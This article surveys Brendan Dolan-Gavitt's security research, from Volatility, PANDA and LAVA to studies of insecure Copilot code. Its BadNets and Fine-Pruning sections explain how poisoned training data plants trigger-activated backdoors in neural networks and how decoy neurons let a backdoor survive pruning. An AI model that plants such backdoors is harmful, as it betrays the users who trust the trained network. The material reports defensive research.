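# Brendan Dolan-Gavitt: from memory forensics to AI agents that find software vulnerabilities

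## Education, Volatility and PANDA: the work before NYU

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who goes by moyix online, is an American computer security researcher. He helped develop Volatility, a tool for examining computer memory, and PANDA, a platform for analysing software as it runs. He then taught at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering for about ten years. He now builds AI agents for offensive security at the company XBOW.

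A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability, which shows that the flaw is real. Dynamic analysis means studying a program by running it and recording what it does, while static analysis means reading the code instead. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code to predict and produce more of it. Dolan-Gavitt did not work with LLMs until the 2020s.

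Dolan-Gavitt earned a BA in mathematics and computer science at Wesleyan University in 2006. His CV from his doctoral years also lists a semester in 2005 spent breaking into Wesleyan's systems for a security audit. From June 2006 to July 2008 he worked at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, where he ran intrusion detection sensors and investigated incidents. He began a PhD at Georgia Tech under Wenke Lee in August 2008. He spent the summers of 2009, 2010 and 2012 at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose researchers became his main co-authors, and interned at Microsoft Research from May 2011 to March 2012. He finished the doctorate in August 2014, held a postdoc at Columbia University and moved to NYU in 2015.

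In his *Research Statement*, Dolan-Gavitt wrote that all this work aimed to minimise the human effort needed to understand the internals of computing systems. Much commercial software comes without source code or any description of its internals, so the people who defend it have to figure out how it works themselves.

### Memory forensics and Volatility

Memory forensics means recovering what a computer was doing from a copy of its working memory (RAM). An investigator who looks only at the disk will miss which programs were running and which network connections they had open. A memory image contains this information, but as hundreds of millions of unlabeled bytes.

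Dolan-Gavitt's first refereed paper, *The VAD tree* (2007), used the tree of virtual address descriptors, or VADs, that the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, maintains for each running program. Each entry records where one range of the program's memory begins and ends and whether it holds a file. An investigator who finds the tree can sort the program's memory into pieces such as code libraries, data files, and space that the program requested. A second paper, in 2008, dealt with the Windows registry, the database of system settings. Windows keeps some registry data only in memory, so a memory image can contain settings that a search of the disk would miss.

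The VAD work became part of Volatility, an open-source framework that can list processes and network connections and rebuild executable files from a memory image. Dolan-Gavitt advised visitors to *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's Research Home Page* to stop using the original VAD scripts because Volatility did the same job. The project grew out of earlier work by AAron Walters and others. Dolan-Gavitt, who did not found it, says he was a core contributor from 2007 to 2010. A slide from his 2014 talk at REcon, a reverse engineering conference, lists his contributions as the VAD plugins, a command shell named volshell and analysis of the graphical interface.

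### The semantic gap

Volatility relies on knowledge, worked out largely by hand, of how particular versions of an operating system lay out their data. The semantic gap is the difference between raw bytes in memory and what an analyst wants to see, such as running programs and open files.

Security researchers had run into the same gap when monitoring virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. A security monitor outside the virtual machine is hard for malware to tamper with, but it can't rely on the operating system for information, since a compromised system might give false answers. It has only the contents of memory and processor registers. In *Leveraging Forensic Tools for Virtual Machine Introspection* (2011), Dolan-Gavitt, Payne and Lee pointed out that forensic tools already did much of the work of interpreting this data. They connected Volatility to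 a live virtual machine and wrote a firewall that allows or blocks traffic according to which program sent it. The firewall took about an hour and 68 lines of Python, compared with 1,094 lines of C for an earlier one of the same kind. They acknowledged the limits of this approach. Many forensic tools of the time supported only one version of Windows XP, and reusing the knowledge that people had built into these tools by hand did not produce any more of it.

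### Robust signatures: finding a process that hides

One of the simplest uses of a memory image is to list the running programs, or processes. Windows XP keeps an EPROCESS record for each process and links the records into a list, so a tool can find one record and follow the links to the rest. But malware with access to the kernel can remove its own record from the list. Its process keeps running, because the part of Windows that allocates processor time tracks it separately, but it no longer appears in the Task Manager or in any forensic tool that follows the links.

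Forensic developers responded with scanners that ignore the list and search all of memory for anything resembling an EPROCESS record. Such a scanner needs a signature, a set of conditions that every genuine record meets, such as a field equal to 3 or a pointer in the kernel's address range. Developers had picked these conditions by eye, and some were poor choices. For example, Windows never uses the record's size field, so malware can set it to zero without disrupting Windows, and a scanner that checks the field will miss the record.

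In *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures*, Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues (2009) looked for the fields that an attacker cannot safely alter. With a modified version of Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, they first logged every access to a process's record while they used twenty applications, from Minesweeper to the Apache web server, for at least five minutes each. Of the record's 221 fields, Windows accessed 72 for all twenty applications and never accessed 32. They discarded the 117 that Windows accessed for only some applications, since an attacker might write a program that never causes Windows to consult them.

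Windows may constantly update a field, such as a performance counter, without depending on its value. So the second stage tested the fields by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to make it fail. The team paused a virtual machine, overwrote one field in a test program's record, resumed the machine and waited 30 seconds. Then they checked whether the machine still answered on the network and whether the program accepted a connection and wrote its expected file. Each of the 72 fields received four kinds of replacement data, five times each, for 1,440 tests in all. Five fields caused a failure every time, including one that the processor needs to locate the process's memory. Another 12 caused failures in more than half of their tests, and 29 never caused one.

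The team took the 15 most robust fields, collected their values from 184 processes in four clean memory images, and derived conditions that all the values met. A typical condition is that a pointer lies in kernel memory and is a multiple of eight. Software then turned the conditions into a Volatility plugin.

They compared the plugin with two existing scanners, PTFinder and Volatility's psscan2, on three images. Two came from the US standards agency NIST. In the third, they had hidden a process using a rootkit (malware that conceals itself or other programs) modified to zero the fields the older scanners relied on. All three scanners found every active process in the NIST images with no false positives, but only the plugin found the hidden process. At first the plugin missed processes that had already ended, because Windows blanks two security fields on exit. Removing the checks on those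 fields fixed the problem.

This is good evidence that the older signatures were weak, but it is less convincing about the strength of the new one. The experiment covered one structure on one version of Windows, and the only evasive attack was one the team had built to defeat the older scanners. Fuzzing also cannot test every value, since at five seconds a test a single 32-bit field would take over 680 years. A field that seems impossible to change safely may therefore have a harmless alternative value that nobody tried. Dolan-Gavitt later wrote that the signatures "make it impossible for attackers to hide objects from memory scans", which goes beyond the paper's claim to make hiding much harder. In their 2011 paper *SigGraph*, Lin, Rhee and colleagues objected that signatures of this type neglect the pointers between kernel structures, and built their own signatures from those relations.

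### Virtuoso: borrowing the operating system's own code

A signature finds a record. Somebody still has to know how to read it, and the layout can change with the next update. Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, in *Virtuoso*, started in 2011 from the observation that every operating system already contains code for turning its own bytes into a list of processes. Ordinary programs call that code all the time. Virtuoso extracts it and runs it from outside the machine, in four steps:

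1. A programmer writes a short program that requests the process list in the documented way, and marks where in memory the answer will appear.
2. The program runs inside a modified copy of QEMU, an emulator (software that imitates a complete computer). Virtuoso logs every instruction that the machine executes, including those in the kernel.
3. Starting from the answer, Virtuoso works backwards through the log and keeps only the instructions that contributed to it. This is dynamic slicing.
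4. Virtuoso merges the slices from several runs, because one run follows only one path through the code, and translates the result into a Python plugin for Volatility. Anything the plugin writes goes to a private copy of memory, so the monitored machine does not change.

For the process lister on Windows XP, one run logged 302,082 elementary operations, and 75,141 of them survived the slicing.

The team wrote six such programs, for jobs like getting the time or listing kernel modules, and tried them on Windows XP, Ubuntu Linux and Haiku, an obscure operating system whose internals no one on the team knew. Linux needed only five of the programs, so there were 17 tests in all, and 16 succeeded. The program for getting the time on Haiku failed because it depends on a processor counter that a memory image does not include.

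Reliability was harder to achieve, because the finished tool lacks any code that never ran during training. The team recorded the Windows process lister 24 times at five-minute intervals, built versions from random subsets of up to 12 recordings, and tested each version on the remaining memory images. Versions built from more recordings succeeded more often. The team also found that recordings made soon after start-up worked better, because Windows works out a process's name only when a program first requests it, and later recordings lacked the code for doing so. A lister built from the first recording alone worked on all 24 images in a fresh set.

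As a security test, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues infected a machine with Hacker Defender, a rootkit that alters the code programs use to request process lists, and had it hide a renamed copy of Notepad. The Virtuoso tool listed both the hidden program and the rootkit's own component. It would not have caught the unlinking trick that the 2009 signatures address, because Virtuoso reproduces what Windows does, and Windows follows the links. They acknowledged this and suggested cross-checking the list against a record of which processes the processor runs.

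Speed was also a weakness. Listing processes took about 0.45 seconds on Windows and 6.4 on Linux, which is fast enough for forensics but too slow for continuous monitoring. According to the paper, a few minutes of computation replaces weeks of expert effort. That is plausible, although nobody timed an expert doing the same job.

### Tappan Zee Bridge: where to listen

A tool like the Virtuoso lister reports only when someone runs it, so it misses any process that starts and finishes between two runs. It also doesn't suit a virus scanner that has to inspect each file as it opens. Virtuoso is also limited to information that the operating system offers to programs, which excludes the web address a user has just typed into a browser.

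In *Tappan Zee (North) Bridge*, Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues (2013) tackled both problems by monitoring memory accesses. When a browser opens a page, it must write the page's web address to memory, and it generally does so from the same place in its code, so anyone monitoring that place can see every web address. They call such a place a tap point and define it by the instruction that accesses memory, the calling function, and the process it belongs to. The calling function matters because programs share general-purpose copying routines. Without it, web addresses, file names and all the other data passing through a routine would be mixed together.

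The difficulty is volume. Ten minutes of Windows 7 produced 18.9 million tap points and 32.8 gigabytes of data. The team offered several ways to search it. If the analyst knows the data, a plain text search will do. If the analyst knows only what kind of data to expect, the software can rank tap points by their resemblance to a sample. It counts how often each pair of bytes occurs and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies P and Q:

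JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here H is Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The result is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. For an analyst with no particular target, the software clusters similar tap points so that the analyst can look at a few from each cluster.

In the tests, the team visited three known websites in seven combinations of browser, operating system and processor, and found a tap point for the web address in every combination. To find where systems handle file names, they opened 100 files named after successive digits of pi on five set-ups. This worked on all five, though on Windows 7 they had to trace four levels of callers to separate files from other named objects. They also located the master secrets that protect encrypted web traffic. They did not know the secret for the Sykipot malware in advance, so the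 software tried every 48-byte sequence written to memory as a key until one decrypted a captured packet.

The resemblance search had more mixed results. With a Linux system log as the sample, it ranked the right tap point in the top ten on all five Unix-like set-ups and first on two. It failed on Windows 7, because Windows stores log events as numeric codes and generates readable text only when someone views them.

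A person still has to check each candidate, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues said they could not guarantee that a tap point would never miss something later. In 2016, Zeng, Fu and Lin presented what they described as the first system to find tap points in a kernel automatically from its compiled code, in *Automatic Uncovering of Tap Points from Kernel Executions*.

Dolan-Gavitt's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and protecting closed-source systems through dynamic analysis* (2014), brings together the work on signatures, Virtuoso and tap points. It also adds a way to measure whether two stretches of code are similar by comparing the data they handle.

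### PANDA: record once, replay exactly

Tappan Zee Bridge could not have run on a live machine, because inspecting every memory access slows the emulator so much that network connections time out and the operating system treats programs as hung. The team therefore built PANDA, the Platform for Architecture-Neutral Dynamic Analysis, to record execution first and analyse it afterwards.

A computer's processor will do the same things if it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs at the same moments. PANDA therefore saves a snapshot of memory and registers, then logs only what enters from outside: data arriving through input ports, hardware interrupts, and data that devices write directly into memory. It also records the instruction count and position at which each input arrived. To replay the execution, PANDA restores the snapshot and supplies each input at the recorded instruction.

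The logs are small relative to the number of instructions they record. In *Repeatable Reverse Engineering with PANDA* (2015), Dolan-Gavitt, Hodosh and colleagues reported that a recording of the FreeBSD operating system starting up, 9.3 billion instructions long, needed 533 megabytes, and that a Windows 7 recording of 8.6 billion instructions needed 9.4 megabytes. Recording and replay do slow execution. Compiling a small program took 35.6 seconds in ordinary QEMU, 66 seconds while recording and 127 seconds in replay. The 2013 paper had put the overhead of recording at only 10 to 20 per cent.

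An analysis of an exact replay can take hours without disturbing what it observes, because the events have already happened. Memory addresses are also the same in every replay, so an analyst can return to an earlier moment and build on previous findings. With an ordinary debugger, the analyst would have to restart the program, and the addresses noted so far would become useless. An analyst can also send the recording to someone else, who will see the identical execution.

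PANDA's analyses run in plugins, small modules that it calls when a chosen event occurs, such as a memory access. One plugin searches for text at tap points, another cuts a short segment out of a long recording, and a third performs taint analysis, which labels a piece of data and tracks everything computed from it. PANDA translates the code of different processors into a common simplified form, so one taint plugin works for all of them.

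Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues demonstrated PANDA in three case studies. In the first, they recovered the check that a 1999 video game applies to its CD keys. They recorded the installer rejecting a random key, then searched the replay for that key and for the error message, which narrowed 60 million instructions to about 200,000. The algorithm accepts one possible key in 27,000, so random guessing soon produced a valid one. In the second, a team member received a recording of an unidentified crash and traced it to a known vulnerability in Internet Explorer, with the help of a plugin that took about 15 hours to write. In the third, they recorded the messaging app LINE, set to the Chinese region, while it sent a harmless message. Searching memory for "Falun" and "Tiananmen" led them to the app's full list of censored words, which it stores encrypted. This took about four hours once they had the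 region setting right. The tool's own makers ran these demonstrations, and no analyst tried the same tasks without PANDA.

In his CV, Dolan-Gavitt wrote that he "helped create" PANDA at Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 2012. When the first version came out in September 2013, moyix (2013), in *Announcing PANDA*, thanked eight contributors, including Tim Leek, Josh Hodosh, Ryan Whelan and Patrick Hulin, who were also the Lincoln Laboratory co-authors of the 2015 paper. Northeastern University also collaborated. PANDA was built on QEMU and took its code translation from an earlier system called S2E. The idea of separating recording from analysis goes back to a project called Aftersight. In the 2015 paper, the team described PANDA as, to their knowledge, the first open-source, widely available system to replay whole machines on several processor types from logs compact enough to share.

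PANDA won an R&D 100 Award in 2015. *Repeatable Reverse Engineering with the Platform for Architecture-Neutral Dynamic Analysis* (Whelan, Leek and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 40 plugins from Lincoln Laboratory, universities and volunteers. Dolan-Gavitt also used PANDA on malware in bulk, and NYU Tandon's *NYU Researcher's "Time Machine" for Analyzing Computer Code Honored By R&D Magazine* put the resulting library at nearly 31,000 entries. The PANDA project now offers a Python package and ready-made virtual machines for five processor types.

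## First years at NYU: planted bugs and backdoored neural networks

Dolan-Gavitt joined NYU's Tandon School of Engineering as an assistant professor in July 2015. He repeatedly wrote papers there with Zhenghao Hu, Yu Hu and Zekun Shen, mostly on finding bugs and on device drivers, according to dblp's publication list, *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CCS Faculty Awarded NSF Grant to Develop Container Security Strategy* (2020) announced a four-year, $1.2 million project that he led with his colleague Justin Cappos. The project aimed to harden the Linux kernel beneath containers, the compartments that keep cloud customers' software apart. His speaker biography for the August 2022 Black Hat conference, in InfoconDB's *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, lists him as an assistant professor. NYU later promoted him to associate professor.

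He shared in R&D 100 Awards, a trade magazine's annual prizes for new technology, for PANDA in 2015 and LAVA in 2020. MIT News' *Eight Lincoln Laboratory technologies named 2020 R&D 100 Award winners* credits LAVA to a team from Lincoln Laboratory, NYU and Northeastern University. In 2022 he received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's main grant for young academics. He also won a distinguished paper award at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where he had two papers: a study of the code assistant GitHub Copilot, and IRQDebloat, on reducing the ways to attack device drivers.

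### LAVA: planting bugs to test bug finders

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually judged a bug-finding tool by running it on real software and counting the bugs it found. This didn't show how many bugs the tool missed, because nobody knew how many the software contained. Collections of known bugs existed, but they were small or artificial. One team took about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real bugs. Published bugs also soon become poor tests, because toolmakers tune their tools to find them. The largest artificial collection had over 86,000 programs, all short and simple.

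In their 2016 paper *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues proposed automatically planting bugs in real programs. LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) edits a program's C source code and supplies an input that triggers each new bug.

LAVA first runs the program on an ordinary input inside PANDA and uses taint analysis to follow each input byte. It uses two measures to find bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. Liveness is the number of branches, or choices between paths through the code, that a byte has helped decide. The taint compute number is the depth of computation between a value and the raw input. A straight copy scores 0, and a value computed from others scores one more than the highest of them. An attacker can set bytes that score low on both measures to almost anything without changing the program's path.

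LAVA then looks for a later function call that such bytes could corrupt. Suppose the call copies data to the memory address d, and b holds four unused input bytes. LAVA replaces d with:

d + (b == 0x6c617661) × b

The comparison equals 0 for almost every input, so the copy goes to the right place. But if the four bytes spell "lava", which is 0x6c617661 when written as a number, the comparison equals 1 and the program writes to an address about 1.8 billion bytes too high. Four random bytes have a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering this. If b isn't available at the call, LAVA adds code that saves its value earlier and retrieves it there. Finally, LAVA recompiles the program and checks that the altered input causes a crash.

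The team tried 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and the share that worked ranged from 9.6 per cent in the command shell bash to 53.2 per cent in readelf, which displays the structure of program files. They estimated that they could add almost 400,000 working bugs to the four programs.

They then tested two well-known tools, which they did not name. One was a fuzzer that favours inputs reaching new code. The other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that lead to a given point in the program. Each had five hours per program on a test set called LAVA-M:

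| Program | Planted bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 2,136 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| md5sum | 57 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| base64 | 44 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| uniq | 28 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 2,265 | 16 | 27 | 41 |

In total, the tools found just under 2 per cent of the bugs. NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* reported that "many popular bug finders" detect merely 2 percent of vulnerabilities, and the headline of CIO's *The truth about bug finders* called the tools "essentially useless". The experiment does not support these claims, because it covered only two tools and 94 per cent of the bugs were in one program. Many of those bugs shared the same function call, and the symbolic execution tool could find only one bug per call. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18 per cent.

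A smaller test on 69 bugs, each in its own copy of the program `file`, shows more about how the tools differ. The team varied how many values of the four bytes would trigger a bug. The fuzzer found 79 per cent of the bugs that about two million values could trigger, 9 per cent of those with about 16,000, and none with 128 or fewer. The symbolic execution tool found at most 21 per cent of any group, but it did no worse when few values would trigger the bug, since solving for one value is no harder than solving for many.

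### Do planted bugs resemble real ones?

The main objection to LAVA is that a tool that finds planted bugs may still be bad at finding the ones programmers make by accident. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in 2016. LAVA planted only buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data, and they did not expect it would ever produce logic errors or flaws in cryptography.

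In *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), the LAVA team planned to give developers fresh buggy programs on demand and grade their results automatically. Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding competition, put much of this plan into practice and provided material for a proper test. It accumulated 55 challenges built from 12 programs, and most of the challenges contained LAVA bugs.

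In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 16 of these challenges and the four LAVA-M programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Dolan-Gavitt and his long-time collaborator Tim Leek were co-authors, so they were partly testing their own invention.

The value that triggers a simple LAVA bug appears as a constant in the compiled program, which gives fuzzers a shortcut. The widely used fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs unaided, but 655 when the team gave it a list of the program's constants. Newer LAVA bugs are designed to prevent this by combining three input values x, y and z in a condition such as xy − z = C, where C is a constant. But a fuzzer can set x and y to zero, which leaves only z to find.

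The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and none of the fuzzers found any of them. However, most of those bugs show up only with a memory checker that the experiment did not use, and all 17 in the network tool tcpdump need command-line options that the contest never set. In a later experiment elsewhere, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in the file utility.

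The locations of the bugs provide stronger evidence. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the code transitions that fuzzers typically discover within an hour. In the three challenges with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one transition away from this path, because LAVA can plant a bug only in code that its sample input has already reached. By contrast, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path to trigger two of the real bugs in the file utility. In the database program SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34 per cent of the code blocks that run when the known bugs occur.

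Bundt and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using LAVA-M to compare fuzzers, but they wanted to improve planted bugs rather than give them up. Dolan-Gavitt's CAREER award, worth $500,000 over five years, pays for an attempt to improve them. According to NYU Tandon, he planned to use LLMs trained on code to write more realistic and varied vulnerabilities, place them on hard-to-discover paths, and generate an exploit for each. He also hoped to cut the cost of preparing capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a secret string, the flag. NYU's student-run CSAW event includes one.

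Planted bugs can also serve as a defence. In *Chaff Bugs*, Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) added thousands of unexploitable bugs to real software, including the web server nginx and the audio library libFLAC. An attacker would probably find one of these first and waste time trying to write an exploit for it. The software still worked normally, and the tools that analysts use to sort crashes rated the bugs as exploitable. This shows only that the bugs can fool tools, and a human attacker may learn to recognise them.

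### BadNets: a backdoor in the training data

In 2017 Dolan-Gavitt began studying flaws deliberately planted in neural networks. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. Training is expensive, so many users pay a cloud company to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it.

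In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest trainer in this position can plant a neural network backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. The network must still perform well on ordinary inputs, because the user will check it on examples that the trainer has not seen. The user also decides the network's structure, so the trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to get the same effect through the weights alone.

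The attacker poisons the training data by copying some of the images, adding the trigger to the copies and giving them a false label, then trains the network on the mixture. Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.9 per cent of triggered images.

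Their more realistic experiment used a detector that sorts US street signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the goal was to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
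| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A user who checked only the average accuracy would probably accept any of these networks. A careful user who checked each class might notice that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 per cent to 82.9 with the yellow square backdoor and 76.3 with the bomb backdoor.

The team had added these stickers to the images digitally. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. They tested only one sign this way, but the result shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset.

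A backdoor can also survive retraining. The team took a US network whose trigger caused random errors and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as someone who downloaded it might. The new network got 74.9 per cent of clean signs right, slightly more than one without the backdoor, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. By amplifying the neurons (the network's individual computing units) that responded to the trigger, the attacker could cut that to 45.1 per cent, but this also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent.

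### Fine-pruning: removing the backdoor

Defenders could also target those neurons, because they were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt three published attacks to test whether a defender who does not know the trigger could remove the backdoor. In one, a particular pair of sunglasses makes a face recognition network identify any wearer as a person the attacker has chosen. In another, background noise makes a speech recognition network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. The third was the street-sign attack, in the version where any wrong answer counts as a success.

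Their first defence was pruning. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron is, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. When the defender accepted a loss of about 4 percentage points in accuracy, pruning cut the attacks' success rates from 99 per cent to 0 for faces, from 77 to 13 for speech and from 98 to 35 for signs.

Liu and colleagues then worked out how an attacker would respond. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and puts the removed neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. On the face network, the attack kept working until pruning reduced accuracy on clean images to below 23 per cent.

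Another option is fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against the ordinary attack, because training changes only the neurons that the data activates, and clean data does not activate the backdoor neurons.

Fine-pruning does both in order. Pruning removes the backdoor neurons if they are separate. If the attacker has merged the backdoor into neurons that also handle clean inputs, fine-tuning changes those neurons and disrupts it. The table gives the attacks' success rates:

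| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points and raised it for signs. It took minutes, while training a large network from scratch could take days. The sign results are still poor for a safety system, even though the attacker's task is easier when any wrong answer will do.

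The team designed the decoy attack to counter pruning alone and did not build one to survive fine-pruning. They acknowledged that they could not rule out an attacker finding weights that keep the backdoor through retraining. They also used only convolutional networks, then standard for images, and could not be sure that the defence would work on the types used for language. The last paper on backdoors in dblp's list of Dolan-Gavitt's work is *NNoculation* (2021), another defence, which he wrote with Garg, Ramesh Karri and others.

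## Research on AI code assistants with Ramesh Karri and Hammond Pearce

Dolan-Gavitt wrote his papers on backdoors with colleagues from NYU's electrical and computer engineering department, first Siddharth Garg and later Ramesh Karri. In 2021 he began a series of studies with Karri and Hammond Pearce on code assistants, LLM tools that write or complete code.

Karri works on hardware security, which deals with flaws and hidden modifications in chips. He co-founded the NYU Center for Cybersecurity in 2009 and now chairs the department, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Ramesh Karri*. Pearce finished a PhD at the University of Auckland in 2020 and became a research assistant professor at NYU. He moved to UNSW Sydney in July 2023, according to UNSW's *CSE welcomes Dr Aditya Joshi and Dr Hammond Pearce* (2023). UNSW now lists him as a senior lecturer, and he is also a visiting scientist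 at NYU, according to NYU Center for Cyber Security's *Hammond Pearce*. Benjamin Tan, another Auckland graduate, held research posts at NYU from 2019 to 2021 and is now an associate professor in Canada, according to the University of Calgary's *Peng Seng Benjamin Tan*. Baleegh Ahmad was in Karri's department when the first study came out.

The hardware researchers had started using LLMs before Copilot existed. In a 2020 project called DAVE, Pearce, Tan and Karri used one to translate English descriptions into Verilog, a language for designing chips. The model got almost 95 per cent of the test tasks right, according to UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), though some in the tech world dismissed the project as a gimmick. Dolan-Gavitt had worked on software bugs, including how to plant them and how to tell whether a tool has found them.

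### Asleep at the Keyboard: how often Copilot's code was vulnerable

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It ran on Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code from GitHub. Public code contains many bugs, so the most likely continuation of a program isn't necessarily the safest.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) measured how often the generated code contained such bugs. They wrote 89 short, incomplete programs, called scenarios. Each was free of flaws at the start, but a careless completion would introduce one. The main experiment covered 18 of the 25 types of software weakness that MITRE lists as most dangerous, with three scenarios for each. They left out the other seven, mostly because nobody can judge them from a single file. They requested 25 completions per scenario and discarded duplicates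 and any that would not compile.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 types of weakness, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% | 24 |
| Variations on one database prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% | 4 |
| Hardware, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 41% | 35 |

In one scenario, Copilot had to complete a program that generates three random decimal numbers and converts them to text. Its top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each number, but the longest possible result needs 48, so the program could write past the end of the space.

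The team checked 57 of the scenarios with CodeQL, GitHub's own static analysis tool, and the other 32 by hand. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and ignored whether the program worked correctly. When in doubt, they counted a program as safe, for example if Copilot's code assembled a dangerous database command but didn't run it. These rules tend to make the count of flaws too low, although CodeQL may also have raised some false alarms.

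Copilot's code was vulnerable about 40 per cent of the time in situations chosen because they are easy to get wrong, but news reports left out that condition. On a set of general programming problems, another group found certain weaknesses in only about 2 per cent of Copilot's answers. The rate also depends heavily on the type of weakness. It was 19 per cent for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into someone else's web page, and 60 per cent for path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder.

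The team then varied one scenario, a task to delete an email address from a database. The risk was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov, who leads a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 |
| Spelling mistakes throughout | 13 of 23 |
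| Added comment "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| Added a second database function, safely written | 0 of 18 |
| Added a second database function, vulnerable | 17 of 18 |

With only about 25 programs per prompt, the difference between using Petrov's name and using no name means little, and Pearce and colleagues warned that their samples might be too small for statistical conclusions. The last two rows show a clearer effect. Copilot copied patterns from the surrounding code, so a project that already had injection flaws was likely to get more of them.

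Copilot had more trouble with Verilog. It often mixed in syntax from related languages, and in one scenario it produced no valid programs. The low share of vulnerable hardware designs is therefore weak evidence that Copilot writes secure Verilog. The same group, with Garg and Shailja Thakur, later built VeriGen, an LLM specifically for Verilog.

The Copilot paper, not IRQDebloat, won the 2022 distinguished paper award, according to the University of Calgary.

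Later studies have looked at less artificial code. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu and colleagues checked snippets that developers had generated with Copilot and used in real projects. According to a review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), 24.5 per cent of their JavaScript snippets had security issues. The review also reports that newer versions of Copilot had improved but still generated insecure code. The two studies sampled very different code, so the drop from 41 to 24.5 per cent doesn't measure that improvement. Neither figure describes the models that programmers use in late 2026.

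### Can the same models fix vulnerabilities?

In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) next studied whether LLMs could repair vulnerable code "zero-shot", meaning without any training for that job. They tested five commercial models, an open one called PolyCoder, and a small one they had trained themselves on C and C++ code from 10,000 popular Linux packages.

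A security tool first finds the bug. Software then builds a prompt from the surrounding code, usually with a comment about the bug, and the LLM writes replacement code. A repair counts as a success if the new program compiles, passes its functional tests and no longer has the bug.

The team began with vulnerable programs that Codex itself had written, 95 with a buffer overflow and 22 with an SQL injection, and requested 500 repairs for each program. Only 2.2 per cent of the valid answers fixed the overflow, against 29.6 per cent for the injection. They then wrote seven small flawed programs and two flawed hardware designs by hand and tried several styles of prompt. For each of the nine, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a working repair. For the seven programs, deleting the bad code without explanation gave a working repair in 40.2 per cent of valid answers. Leaving the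 bad code in as a comment, along with the error message, raised this to 52.5 per cent, because the models needed to see what the original code was meant to do.

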